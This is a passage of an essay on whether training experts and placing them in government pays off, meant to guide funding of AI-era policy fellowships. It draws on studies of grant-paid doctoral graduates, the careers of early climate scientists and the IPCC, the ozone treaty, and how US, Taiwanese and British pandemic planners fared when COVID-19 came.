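Robert Oppenheimer is credited with saying that the best way to send knowledge is to wrap it up in a person. In *Wrapping it up in a person*, Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015) followed 3,197 people who received doctorates between 2009 and 2011 and had been paid from research grants while they studied. They did this by matching the payrolls of eight large Midwestern universities to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings.

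| Where they worked the year after leaving | Grant-paid doctoral graduates | All US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 57.1% | 10.7% |
| Companies that do research | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Companies that do no research | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Government | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Those who went into industry often joined the kinds of company that Bush had hoped science would help. Drug manufacturers, semiconductor makers and computer systems designers each employed a share of the graduates 4 to 19 times as large as their share of all American workers. Restaurants and grocery stores rarely hired them. The median workplace that employed the graduates had 1,084 staff and paid more than $90,000 per worker, compared with 73 staff and about $33,000 for the country as a whole.

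Zolas and colleagues say that they describe careers without explaining them. The study has no comparison group of similar people without grants, and people who finish a doctorate in engineering would probably have found good jobs anyway. The records also stop covering anyone who leaves the United States. A high salary reflects what an employer thinks a person is worth, which may differ from what the public gained by paying for the training.

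The government row matters most for the claim about AI. Researchers paid by grants were barely more likely than other American workers to go into government. If the 74 people who took GovAI's three-month fellowship in 2025 had gone into government at the same rate, about three would have done so. The real number is surely higher, since people who want to work on policy apply to GovAI for that reason. But good research training does not by itself put people in a position to influence decisions, and most of the public benefits that economists have counted did not depend on researchers being in such positions.

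### From thousands of employers to a few offices

The returns to basic research depend on large numbers. A country that trains thousands of chemists a year doesn't need to know which of them will matter. If a drug company has no use for one, a battery maker or a water authority may, and the average return can be excellent even if half of them leave chemistry. Funding space governance fellows is much riskier, because only a handful of people will draft the American position on lunar mining, and a fellow who is elsewhere that week will contribute almost nothing to that decision, however good the training was. A return of 28% on a whole country's research is therefore very weak evidence about the return on training people for a few posts.

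The two cases also have different timetables. Martin and Tang warn that the full benefits of research can take decades to appear, and that early assessments miss most of them. The NIH doctors needed much of a career to reach the top of their profession. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion that may begin within a decade, so a programme that starts in 2026 could easily run out of time. Zolas and colleagues found most of their graduates in new jobs within a year, but reaching a senior position takes much longer, so a funder with little time should probably aim for junior jobs close to a minister.

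Trainees may also learn less in a new field. Martin and Tang attribute the value of graduates to being taught by active researchers, and those researchers work in fields with many tested results. In a field as new as the political rights of digital minds, the teacher may know only a little more than the student, and neither can test their ideas by experiment.

The training may be useful even if its subject turns out to be the wrong one. A 2003 study cited by Martin and Tang found that scientists who had moved into industry mainly brought ways of solving complicated problems, and made less use of the latest theories. For this reason, Martin and Tang worry that schemes that send students to work on company projects might give them practical experience at the expense of broader and longer-lasting skills. This concern supports Dafoe's preference for training people through research, though Martin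 and Tang do not compare the two kinds of training.

A funder should consider tacit knowledge carefully when choosing what kind of research to pay for. The laboratories that wanted a laser could learn from somebody who had one, but nobody has yet settled a dispute over a Moon covered in self-building factories, so Ruth has no experienced person to learn from. The nearest equivalents are diplomats who have negotiated space treaties or lawyers who have argued over fishing rights and the seabed, and she would learn more of what they know by working beside them than by reading their articles. She will need what she learns that way most if AI systems, which learn largely from what people have written down, soon know everything in the articles.

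## Did early climate scientists reach positions of influence, and did it help?

In the 1950s, climate scientists were in roughly the same position as people working on post-AGI problems now. A few of them thought a serious problem might arrive within a century, no government office was responsible for it, and only governments could do much about it. Scientists had understood since the nineteenth century that burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat near the Earth's surface. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, credits scientists with first alerting politicians to the danger. Several early climate scientists also reached influential posts, so their careers show what can happen when experts get into position.

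### Roger Revelle and his student

The oceanographer Roger Revelle ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. In the mid-1950s he became convinced that the oceans would probably not absorb all the CO2 that industry was producing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of how Washington dealt with climate science, he told officials and journalists about this before he published it. He also told a congressional committee that severe climate shocks might follow within a century, though he had really come to Washington to ask for more money for all of geophysics. Some of the money geophysicists won in that campaign paid for Charles David Keeling, a chemist Revelle had hired, to measure CO2 in the air. Keeling's readings rose year after year and did a lot to keep officials interested through the 1960s.

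In 1965 Revelle led the group that wrote about CO2 for President Johnson's science advisers. Physics Today calls their 23-page appendix the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. The group estimated that CO2 in the air would rise by 14 to 30% by 2000, and an article posted by the Bay Planning Coalition (2015) gives the actual rise as 15.5%. They also told Johnson that no single country could control the climate changes that might result.

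Revelle had useful expertise, and the president's advisers listened to him. But nobody in the government was responsible for the climate, and many other environmental problems looked more urgent than CO2. When a scientist briefing an official on a 1979 report said that problems might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

Hart's *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy* (1992) examines how leading scientists pressed for climate research between 1957 and 1974, a subject he returned to with David Victor in a 1993 article on scientific elites. The scientists built research institutions where they could direct the money, took sides in a dispute between agencies over rainmaking, and later borrowed the language of the environmental movement. Hart judges that none of this worked particularly well, and that a more deliberate political strategy might have done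 better. By 1974 the federal government was still spending less than $20 million a year on climate research. Segerie's complaint about AI researchers applies here too, because the scientists mostly used their access to ask for more research. In 1977, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Revelle thought warming of 6°C was possible by the middle of the 21st century, but it still did not recommend any change in energy policy.

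Revelle had also moved on to other work, leaving Scripps in 1963 to found a centre for population studies at Harvard. For more than a decade his main interest was world hunger. One of his students there in the late 1960s was Al Gore, who has often said that Revelle's course introduced him to global warming. Gore later held congressional hearings on it and became vice president in 1993. That year he backed an energy tax that failed in the Senate. In 1997 he flew to Kyoto to help negotiators agree the first binding cuts in emissions, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries.

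Gore is about the best result a teacher could hope for, since he took the subject seriously and became vice president. But he did not get the United States to cut emissions early. A funder who had paid for Revelle's course in the hope of producing a student like him would also have waited 25 years, with no way of knowing which student it would be.

### Bert Bolin takes the international route

In the 1970s few climate scientists could reach senior officials in their own governments. They had more success at the United Nations, according to the American Institute of Physics's history of international climate work. Robert White, for example, ran the US Weather Bureau and then the agency responsible for all the government's weather and ocean science. He also represented the US at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's association of weather services, and used each position to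 influence the other.

Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, became the most important of these organisers. From 1968 to 1971 he chaired the committee behind a global programme of atmospheric research. His colleagues chose him less for his science than for his skill at getting people from different countries and disciplines to work together, and Sweden's neutrality also helped. He kept his professorship in Stockholm throughout, and in the 1980s he also advised the Swedish government.

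In 1985 experts from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that greenhouse gases could warm the Earth by several degrees. New calculations suggested that methane and other gases could together cause about as much warming as CO2, so the changes they had expected in a century might come within their own lifetimes. Because they attended as individuals rather than officials, they were free to suggest that governments consider a treaty. Bolin wrote up the conference in a 500-page report. The press ignored it and hardly anyone read it, but it could still have an effect because Bolin knew whom to tell. He and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who ran the UN Environment Programme, made sure that the leaders of international science heard about the recommendations.

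The immediate result was disappointing. In 1986 the conference's sponsors set up an advisory group of six experts, including Bolin, who later recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

### Who created the IPCC?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, replaced it. The IPCC organises scientists to review the research on climate change and report to governments. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, shows that the WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body in June 1987, before any of the meetings that participants often credit with the IPCC's creation. In their account, scientists' workshops in 1987 led to a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, which led to the IPCC.

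In Agrawala's account, the process started when Tolba wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action. American agencies could not agree on a reply. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) liked the idea of a climate treaty, while the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Energy Department objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The agencies agreed to ask for a new assessment by government-appointed experts. This gave opponents of a treaty more time but also made one more likely eventually.

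Scientists were therefore not in charge when governments decided to create the IPCC. The American Institute of Physics names the Reagan administration as the panel's main architect and thinks the rule that every government must agree to the panel's conclusions was likely to paralyze it. The panel avoided paralysis partly because nearly all the delegates were scientists, who expected anyone who objected to give a reason.

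Two lesser-known scientists influenced the form the IPCC took. N. Sundararaman, an American aviation official on loan to the WMO, began his career in the early 1970s on a large US study of whether supersonic aircraft would harm the atmosphere. The study covered science, effects and policy together, and he persuaded his former colleagues in American agencies that the new panel should also cover all three. He helped draft the 1987 resolution and then became the IPCC's first secretary. Bo Döös, a former director of the World Climate Programme, proposed a structure based on a panel that had overseen a weather experiment in the 1970s.

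This is good evidence for Dafoe's view that unwritten experience can matter when officials have to design something quickly. Neither man was famous or could have known in 1975 that he would need what he was learning. They were in the right offices because they had spent their careers in and around weather agencies.

Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental character had in turn educated many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. He thought this was key to getting the treaty signed. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC himself, also describes a drawback of this design. Because governments approve the summaries line by line, many people regard them as political documents.

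### Houghton, Hansen and Watson

John Houghton, an atmospheric physicist, became head of Britain's Met Office in 1983. From 1988 he led the IPCC's science working group, whose 1990 report gave treaty negotiators an agreed account of the problem. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had trained as a chemist and could follow her scientific briefings. She gave a speech about global warming in September 1988 and announced more money for climate research, though most of it was moved from other programmes or relabelled. British emissions fell in the 1990s, but mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas, which they would have done without Houghton.

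James Hansen, who ran a NASA research institute in New York, had the largest audience. In June 1988, during a heatwave, he told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a natural variation. His testimony made front pages and helped turn global warming into a public issue. The decision to create the IPCC had been made a year earlier, so his testimony played no part in it. Hansen's government job gave his words weight but also gave his superiors some control over them. In 1989 the White House budget office altered his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain. Hansen said so at the hearing, which Gore chaired.

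Robert Watson had the career closest to what a field-builder would design. He organised international assessments of the ozone layer while at NASA, joined the White House science office in 1993, and succeeded Bolin as chair of the IPCC in 1997. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the new Bush administration a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The next year the administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

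The trouble opponents took over Watson suggests that he made a difference. Yet the IPCC's next report, in 2007, expressed more confidence than Watson's had that people were causing the warming. By then hundreds of scientists wrote and reviewed each report under settled procedures, and it mattered less who chaired the panel. If Bolin's generation left something lasting, much of it was in those procedures.

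### Rising emissions

The Toronto conference of 1988, where scientists outnumbered politicians, called for a cut in global emissions to 20% below their 1988 level by 2005. Emissions instead rose by more than a third. The treaty governments signed in 1992 contained no binding cuts.

Bolin's history of the IPCC, *A history of the science and politics of climate change*, blames the delay in cutting emissions partly on how long it took to resolve the scientific uncertainties. Skolnikoff argues in *From Science to Policy* that political and economic forces decided American climate policy, and that politicians used the science only to support positions they had reached for other reasons. If Bolin is right, better assessments or more persuasive advisers could have brought cuts forward. If Skolnikoff is right, they would have made much less difference in the United States.

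Some early warnings may have had an effect decades later. In 1965 Revelle's group described CO2 as a possible pollutant, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 covers greenhouse gases. The justices wrote that climate science had been in its infancy when Congress passed the act. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, by Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, challenges this with archival evidence of what scientists and officials already knew. Still, the government's power to act came from a broad definition in a law that Congress had written mainly to deal with smog.

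### An insider who advised waiting

Not all the climate experts in high positions wanted governments to act. William Nierenberg, a physicist and a later director of Scripps, chaired the committee that the National Academy of Sciences set up after Congress asked for a study of CO2 in 1980. The committee's report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983 and recommended more research and no immediate change in energy policy. Nierenberg summed up its message as "concern, but not panic". The EPA had published a more alarming report two days earlier, and the Reagan administration used *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA's report was overblown.

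In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of rewriting the report's conclusions to play down the worries of the physical scientists on his committee. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) went through the committee's papers for *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* and replied that the members had agreed with what they signed. The first author had a reason to defend Nierenberg, who was his father.

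Some of the reply is still convincing. Revelle was on the committee, and the sea-level forecast he wrote for it was lower than earlier ones. Most of the outside reviewers thought the report was balanced. Even the EPA report did not propose cuts. It calculated that banning coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce warming by 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C, but described a ban as politically impossible. In 1983 it was ordinary for a climate expert to advise caution.

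Nierenberg's later career is harder to defend. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that in 1989 attributed much of the past century's warming to the sun and briefed the White House on its findings. He got that hearing because of his standing as a scientist. The people who run a fellowship can't control how, twenty years later, fellows use the expertise and credibility they gained from it.

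### Why the ozone treaty came faster

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. These gases, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The agreement came 13 years after chemists discovered the danger in 1974. Governments took about 35 years after Revelle's warning to Congress to agree on a climate treaty, and it included no binding cuts.

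The political scientist Peter Haas explained agreements like this through "epistemic communities". In his *Introduction* (Haas 1992) to a journal issue that also covered whaling and nuclear arms control, he defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to applying their skills to it. They gain influence when politicians face a technical question and can't tell what their country's interests are. The politicians ask the experts, whose answers help to define those interests. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes the normal one.

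This is close to Dafoe's field-building model, which seems to have worked for the ozone treaty. Haas found in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that the ozone community gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas counted as members. Several were scientists, including Watson at NASA. Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators, was also a member, so the experts partly overlapped with the people who had the power to sign.

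Tolba had just helped negotiate the first ozone convention, in 1985, and wanted to do the same for climate. Watson also worked on both problems. Agrawala thinks the evidence on climate in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone had been when governments signed that convention. Organised opposition does not explain the difference in outcome either, since Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Merchants of Doubt*, describe persistent efforts by industry representatives and others to discredit the ozone science too.

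The economics of cutting CFCs and CO2 were very different. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies were central because the problem lent itself to a technological solution. Some countries and companies stood to gain from a ban. Cutting CO2 meant rebuilding the energy supply of every economy, and coal and oil had no comparable substitutes. Influential governments backed an ozone convention before the negotiations, but no such coalition existed for the climate in 1985.

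The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, which rich countries were supposed to stop using by 2005. The treaty and much of the system of expert advice were the same, but American strawberry growers had no substitute they liked, and the United States won exemptions for them for years afterward.

Haas accepts that the influence of experts depends on how power is distributed. In one case in his collection, the planning of the post-war economy, experts' agreement had an effect only in areas away from the main political fights. In climate policy, oil companies and oil-exporting countries knew their interests without help from scientists.

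Ruth's ban on exclusive lunar claims resembles the ozone treaty in some ways. Only a few countries and companies can reach the Moon, and no industry depends on mining it yet. But a country with nearly all the world's launch capacity might quickly work out what it would gain by refusing a ban. Ruth's advice will probably matter most before anyone has a mine to protect, possibly several years before 2031.

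### The scientists who never got a post

The people in this history are included because they became prominent, and arguments about positioning generally share this flaw of judging by known successes. Nobody seems to have counted the climate scientists who hoped to influence policy and did not. G. S. Callendar, an engineer, did the most important work on the greenhouse effect before 1950 as an amateur in his spare time. In the 1950s the physicist Gilbert Plass revived the theory with calculations he wrote up in the evenings, while working on weapons for Lockheed. Neither held a position that let him affect climate policy, though later scientists built on their published work.

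Those who did reach influential positions were not young.

| Scientist | Position | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Revelle | Led the CO2 group for the president's science advisers, 1965 | 56 |
| William Nierenberg | Chair of the Academy's CO2 committee, 1980 | 61 |
| James Hansen | Senate testimony as head of a NASA institute, 1988 | 47 |
| John Houghton | Leader of the IPCC's science working group, 1988 | 56 |
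| Bert Bolin | First chair of the IPCC, 1988 | 63 |
| Robert Watson | Chair of the IPCC, 1997 | 49 |

The scientists who reached positions of influence rose through ordinary scientific careers that lasted decades, not through a programme for placing people in government. Governments turned to them because they were already eminent. Ruth will be 33 in 2031, so Sundararaman is a more realistic model for her. He influenced the IPCC from a mid-level post by helping to draft a resolution, but even he did so 16 years after joining the aircraft study.

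## What happened to pandemic planners when a pandemic came?

Pandemic planners had only weeks to win governments over, not the decades climate scientists had, so their experience is closer to Ruth's when the White House wanted an answer by Friday. The American government began serious pandemic planning in 2005, and most of the people who led the work were still in health or disease research when COVID-19 arrived in January 2020.

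### The White House team of 2005

In 2005 President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and asked what the government would do if it happened again. Rajeev Venkayya, a doctor who ran biodefence policy at the White House, led the planning that followed. The administration published a national strategy in November 2005 and a detailed plan for carrying it out in May 2006. Venkayya borrowed specialists from other agencies to write the plan, among them Richard Hatchett, a cancer doctor, and Carter Mecher, an intensive-care doctor from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Neither was an epidemiologist, and both learned the subject by working on the plan.

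A vaccine against a new influenza strain would take months to make, so Hatchett and Mecher looked for ways to slow the disease in the meantime. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. No single measure seemed strong enough to do that, but several weak ones might work together if they started before there were many cases. The measures included closing schools, keeping the families of sick people at home and cancelling large gatherings.

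Many experts thought this was a bad idea. A 2006 review, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, cited an earlier finding that closing schools, churches and theatres in 1918 had not demonstrably worked in American cities. The same year, Thomas Inglesby, Jennifer Nuzzo and other biosecurity researchers argued that communities cope best with an epidemic when normal social life is least disrupted. AIER, a free-market think tank, reposted their paper during the COVID-19 pandemic as an argument against lockdowns.

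Hatchett, Mecher and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch answered by comparing 17 American cities in 1918. Cities that had brought in several measures early had peak death rates about half those of the others. Total deaths were only about 20% lower, and that difference was less statistically certain. The most famous contrast was between St. Louis, which acted two days after its first reported cases, and Philadelphia, which waited about two weeks longer to take almost the same measures and had more than twice the death rate.

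Other researchers got similar results. Howard Markel and colleagues studied 43 cities, as *The influenza of 1918* recounts, and another team estimated that social distancing had cut deaths by 10 to 30%, according to the review *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*. But in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, Barry (2007), the historian whose book had prompted this work, questioned the historical evidence for two of the largest cities.

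In February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance based on the team's approach, advising communities to close schools for up to twelve weeks in a severe pandemic. The guidance came out about two months before the 17-city study, so CDC officials had heard the argument from the people who made it before it appeared in a journal. All five conditions held for Hatchett and Mecher, who were then working for the White House, though the decision was about a future pandemic.

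### Where the planners were in January 2020

| Planner | Earlier work at the White House | Job in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeev Venkayya | Led the 2005 strategy | Ran the vaccine business of Takeda, a drug company |
| Richard Hatchett | Helped write the 2006 plan | Head of CEPI, which pays for vaccine development |
| Carter Mecher | Helped write the 2006 plan, and stayed on under President Obama | Adviser in the VA's public health office |
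| James Lawler | Medical preparedness policy under Bush and Obama | Researcher in Nebraska |
| Robert Kadlec | Biodefence adviser, 2007 to 2009 | Head of preparedness at the health department |

All five people in the table were still working on disease or medicine more than a decade later, which a fellowship programme would count as a success. But only Kadlec had a formal part in the government's response, in a post created by a 2006 law he had helped write as a Senate aide.

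In mid-January Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer of the Department of Homeland Security, started an email chain for former colleagues. They named it "Red Dawn" after a 1984 film in which a few young Americans fight off an invasion. Mecher soon became one of its most outspoken members. In late January he warned that the outbreak would be bad however one looked at the numbers, according to published emails reported in *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (Kime 2020).

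The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) describes what happened next. On 3 February Mecher compared distancing measures to a fire extinguisher, which works on a pan of burning grease but not on a house half ablaze. The next day he estimated that the United States was a couple of weeks behind China. On 9 February he sent Kadlec slides, made entirely from public data, suggesting that the virus spread more easily than the 2009 swine flu and killed a far larger share of the people who caught it. Kadlec found them helpful and frightening, and wanted to show them to the heads of the CDC and the government's infectious disease institute.

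For weeks, federal officials continued trying to keep the virus out of the country with airport checks and contact tracing. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told the public to expect severe disruption, and the White House responded by taking control of the agency's public statements. The first federal guidance on distancing came two days later, but national measures did not begin until 16 March, 55 days after the first confirmed American case. By then Kadlec, who was supposed to be leading the health department's response, had lost his place in the White House task force's meetings.

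The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account about a Republican administration, but the emails themselves are hard to dispute. The emails got less attention than their list of recipients suggests. Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious disease institute and received at least one of the messages, told ABC News that he "didn't pay that much attention" to them. Dan Hanfling, a disaster-response doctor in the group, said it was hard to know how much had reached senior officials.

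The people who disagreed with Mecher had reasons too. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told ABC News that his staff had traced about 850 contacts of 12 early cases and found only two infections, both in the patients' partners. The virus seemed to spread slowly, partly because the CDC was mostly testing people who had travelled to China or been in contact with a known case. Mecher and Hatchett had also wanted schools closed in 2009 against swine flu, which turned out to be mild. Officials who remembered that could reasonably wonder whether the two men were making the same mistake again.

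Mecher met four of the conditions to some degree. He had learned something useful, stayed in the field and understood this virus quickly. His expertise fitted the problem less well in one respect. The 2007 guidance relied heavily on closing schools because children spread influenza so effectively, but children turned out to matter less in spreading COVID-19, and many American schools stayed closed far longer than twelve weeks. He clearly lacked an influential role, since an adviser at the VA could prepare veterans' hospitals but could not order closures elsewhere.

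The 2007 work still helped settle which measures governments used. When states and then the White House finally acted, they closed schools, limited gatherings and asked people to stay at home, much as the guidance had suggested. *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of measures against the new virus, cited the comparison of cities as a precedent. But deciding when to use these measures required someone with authority who was already convinced.

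### Would the closed office have helped?

In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, closed the global health security directorate at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The Obama administration had created the directorate after the 2014 Ebola epidemic so that the White House would always have someone whose job was pandemics. Its head, Timothy Ziemer, left the government, and Bolton moved other staff into a directorate that also dealt with weapons. Defenders of the change said the work had continued there. Critics thought pandemics would now have to compete with other issues for staff attention.

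The closure made it harder for a trained person to hold an influential role, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because at least one warning reached the president quickly. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, had reported on the SARS epidemic as a journalist in China. In late January, Chinese scientists told him that the new virus was spreading out of control, that about half the cases had no symptoms, and that he should compare it to the 1918 flu rather than to SARS in 2003. The Senate committee found that this information went to Trump immediately. Pottinger then argued through much of February for stopping travel from Europe, but Trump did not announce a ban until 11 March, too late to keep the virus out. Despite his relevant experience and senior post close to the president, Pottinger could not change that decision in time, because public health officials doubted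 that travel bans worked and others worried about the economy.

After the pandemic, Congress tried to fix the gap by requiring a White House office for pandemic preparedness (Healio, *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic*, 2024), but the law did not guarantee that the office would be staffed. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records on the administration's planning and on its preparedness director because it doubted that the White House was ready for another outbreak.

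Unlike Mecher, the influenza specialist Rick Bright led a federal agency when the pandemic came. He had run BARDA, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, since 2016. In April 2020 the health department moved him to a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bright filed a whistleblower complaint saying that his superiors had punished him for resisting the wide use of hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment that Trump had promoted, and for pressing early for more masks. The department disputed this. Bright and his immediate superior, Kadlec, fell out despite their shared background in biodefence.

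Bright had the knowledge and the role, but he lost the role in the middle of the crisis. If his account is right, he lost it because he tried to use it. Officials in charge of AI have had similar trouble, so a programme that places people in government should expect some of them to last only until their first serious disagreement.

### The people who could act

Barney Graham had been preparing for a new virus at the NIH's Vaccine Research Center. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognise its earlier shape. Graham and his collaborators studied MERS, a coronavirus that emerged in 2012, and found that changing two of the spike's amino acids would hold it in that shape. They published the method in 2017. Graham also wanted scientists to develop a vaccine for at least one member of every dangerous family of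 viruses, so that they could adapt it when a related virus appeared.

Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence on about 10 January 2020. Within days, Graham's team and Moderna settled on a vaccine design using the same two changes. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the day the White House announced its first national distancing measures.

All five conditions held for Graham. The Red Dawn group had failed at changing the decision, but this was much easier for Graham because his own team largely chose the design, and no governor or president had to agree that the situation was serious before he started. The published research also mattered, because Pfizer and BioNTech, which used the same two changes in their vaccine, could learn the method from it without hiring him. Graham is a good example of a trained person in the right place, but he had also already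 produced something that others could use.

Hatchett is an even more useful case because he was in both stories. He worked at CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund that governments and charities set up in 2017 to pay for vaccines against diseases that companies tend to neglect. On 23 January 2020, when there were fewer than a thousand confirmed cases in the world, CEPI announced grants for three coronavirus vaccines, including Moderna's. During the same weeks, Hatchett belonged to an email group whose advice on distancing the American government was ignoring. He had the same knowledge in both roles, but at CEPI he had money to act on it.

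Hatchett's post was only one difference. If the alarm is false, the public loses little by spending a few million dollars on vaccine research but a great deal by closing schools, so even a better-placed Hatchett might have lost the argument about schools. His influence also had limits in his own field. CEPI helped to found COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines among countries, which aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply for themselves, and nobody at CEPI could stop them.

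Matthew Hepburn, an Army infectious disease doctor, had worked on medical preparedness at the White House and then run pandemic research for the Pentagon. On the Red Dawn email chain, he advised treating the outbreak as the next pandemic and scaling back if it faded. That spring he took charge of vaccine development in Operation Warp Speed, the government programme that paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The Senate committee, which criticised most of the rest of the federal response, judged the programme a success that built on years of earlier research funding.

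The five conditions held for Hepburn, but it is hard to judge how much difference he made. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, and General Gustave Perna ran Warp Speed, which had billions of dollars to spend, and another capable army doctor might have done nearly as well in Hepburn's job. Kadlec, who could not get distancing adopted in February, also helped to start Warp Speed, the government's biggest success.

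### Taiwan's vice president

Taiwan's vice president in January 2020 was Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist. He had become health minister in May 2003, during a SARS outbreak that killed dozens of people in Taiwan. Officials had begun checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Taiwan, with nearly 24 million people, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

Chen Chien-jen meets all five conditions on paper, and his career is the one a field-builder would most like to copy. But Taiwan's success probably owes more to what he and others built after SARS than to having an epidemiologist as vice president. The government had strengthened its disease-control laws and set up a national command centre in 2004. The health minister who led the daily response in 2020, Chen Shih-chung, was a dentist. Chen Chien-jen left office in May 2020, and deaths stayed very low for another year.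 As an island, Taiwan could also close its borders more easily than most places.

The experience that mattered was also widely shared in Taiwan, where thousands of officials, nurses and airport staff remembered SARS, as did the public. A fellowship can teach a few people about a danger, but it can't give a whole country that experience.

### British experts who agreed with each other

Britain had 368 suspected cases of SARS in 2003 but only one confirmed infection, and as a result it learned much less than harder-hit countries. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, describes an exercise held that June that showed the need for contact tracing, border checks and plans for care homes. Philip Mortimer, a senior virologist, warned the same year that a further outbreak might not be controllable and that the country needed permanent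 laboratories and tracing staff. Britain did not build up any of this on the scale that COVID-19 would require.

Britain prepared in detail for influenza instead. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, a former judge, concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment included two worst cases for infectious disease:

| Scenario in the 2019 assessment | Deaths | Other casualties |
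|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023 the official count of British deaths involving COVID-19 was over 225,000. The lower scenario was based on SARS, which had not spread easily. An expert committee had cautioned in 2013 that it could not estimate how likely or how serious anything worse would be, but the health department still used SARS as its only model. Officials also assumed they could treat the victims of a pandemic but not prevent most infections, so they had no plan for large-scale testing and tracing. The department claimed for years to have a national plan for SARS, but nobody could produce one when Hallett asked for it.

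People disagree about whether influenza planning was useless for a coronavirus. Domestic Preparedness, an American publication for emergency managers, argues that the 2005 strategy and the 2006 plan were relevant to any pandemic despite their titles. That is true of the American plans, since social distancing works against anything that spreads through contact, and the Red Dawn group adapted the idea within weeks. The same claim would greatly overstate the value of the British strategy of 2011, which the government virtually abandoned as soon as a real pandemic came. The usefulness of influenza expertise depended on whether people had prepared to slow a disease or only to cope with it.

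British advisers had access to power, but their committees mostly answered questions that officials put to them. Hallett describes so many expert committees that some members were unsure how they fitted together. Wendy Barclay, a virologist who advised the government, said she had known what her committee had to answer but not how the answers fitted into the whole plan. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought it would have been very surprising for scientists to propose something like a lockdown between emergencies without a senior politician asking about it. Even a well-placed adviser may therefore have little effect on a problem that nobody has thought to ask about.

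Hallett also blames "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. A professional institute and nine witnesses, including a former prime minister, a former chancellor and Whitty, said it had contributed to the failure. Two other witnesses, including the head of Britain's new health security agency, rejected the idea. Politicians have an obvious reason to like an explanation that spreads the blame so widely, but Hallett found that the health department, the Cabinet Office and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all come to believe, mistakenly, that Britain was well prepared and that planning for influenza was enough.

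Haas's epistemic communities get some of their influence from shared beliefs. Ozone experts could push governments toward a treaty because they agreed with one another. British pandemic experts also agreed with one another, which helped keep a bad plan in place. A young field is more prone to shared mistakes than an old one, because a few teachers and funders may shape nearly everybody's training. Of the five conditions, the British advisers mainly fell short on having learned something useful and having relevant expertise.

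One of the better corrections came from a non-expert, the health secretary Jeremy Hunt. In a 2016 exercise, officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive-care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials then wrote new rules for such decisions. Hallett wants governments to bring in "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official advice, including some members who know little about the subject. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), her second report also recommends open recruitment of experts to SAGE, the main scientific advisory group in emergencies.

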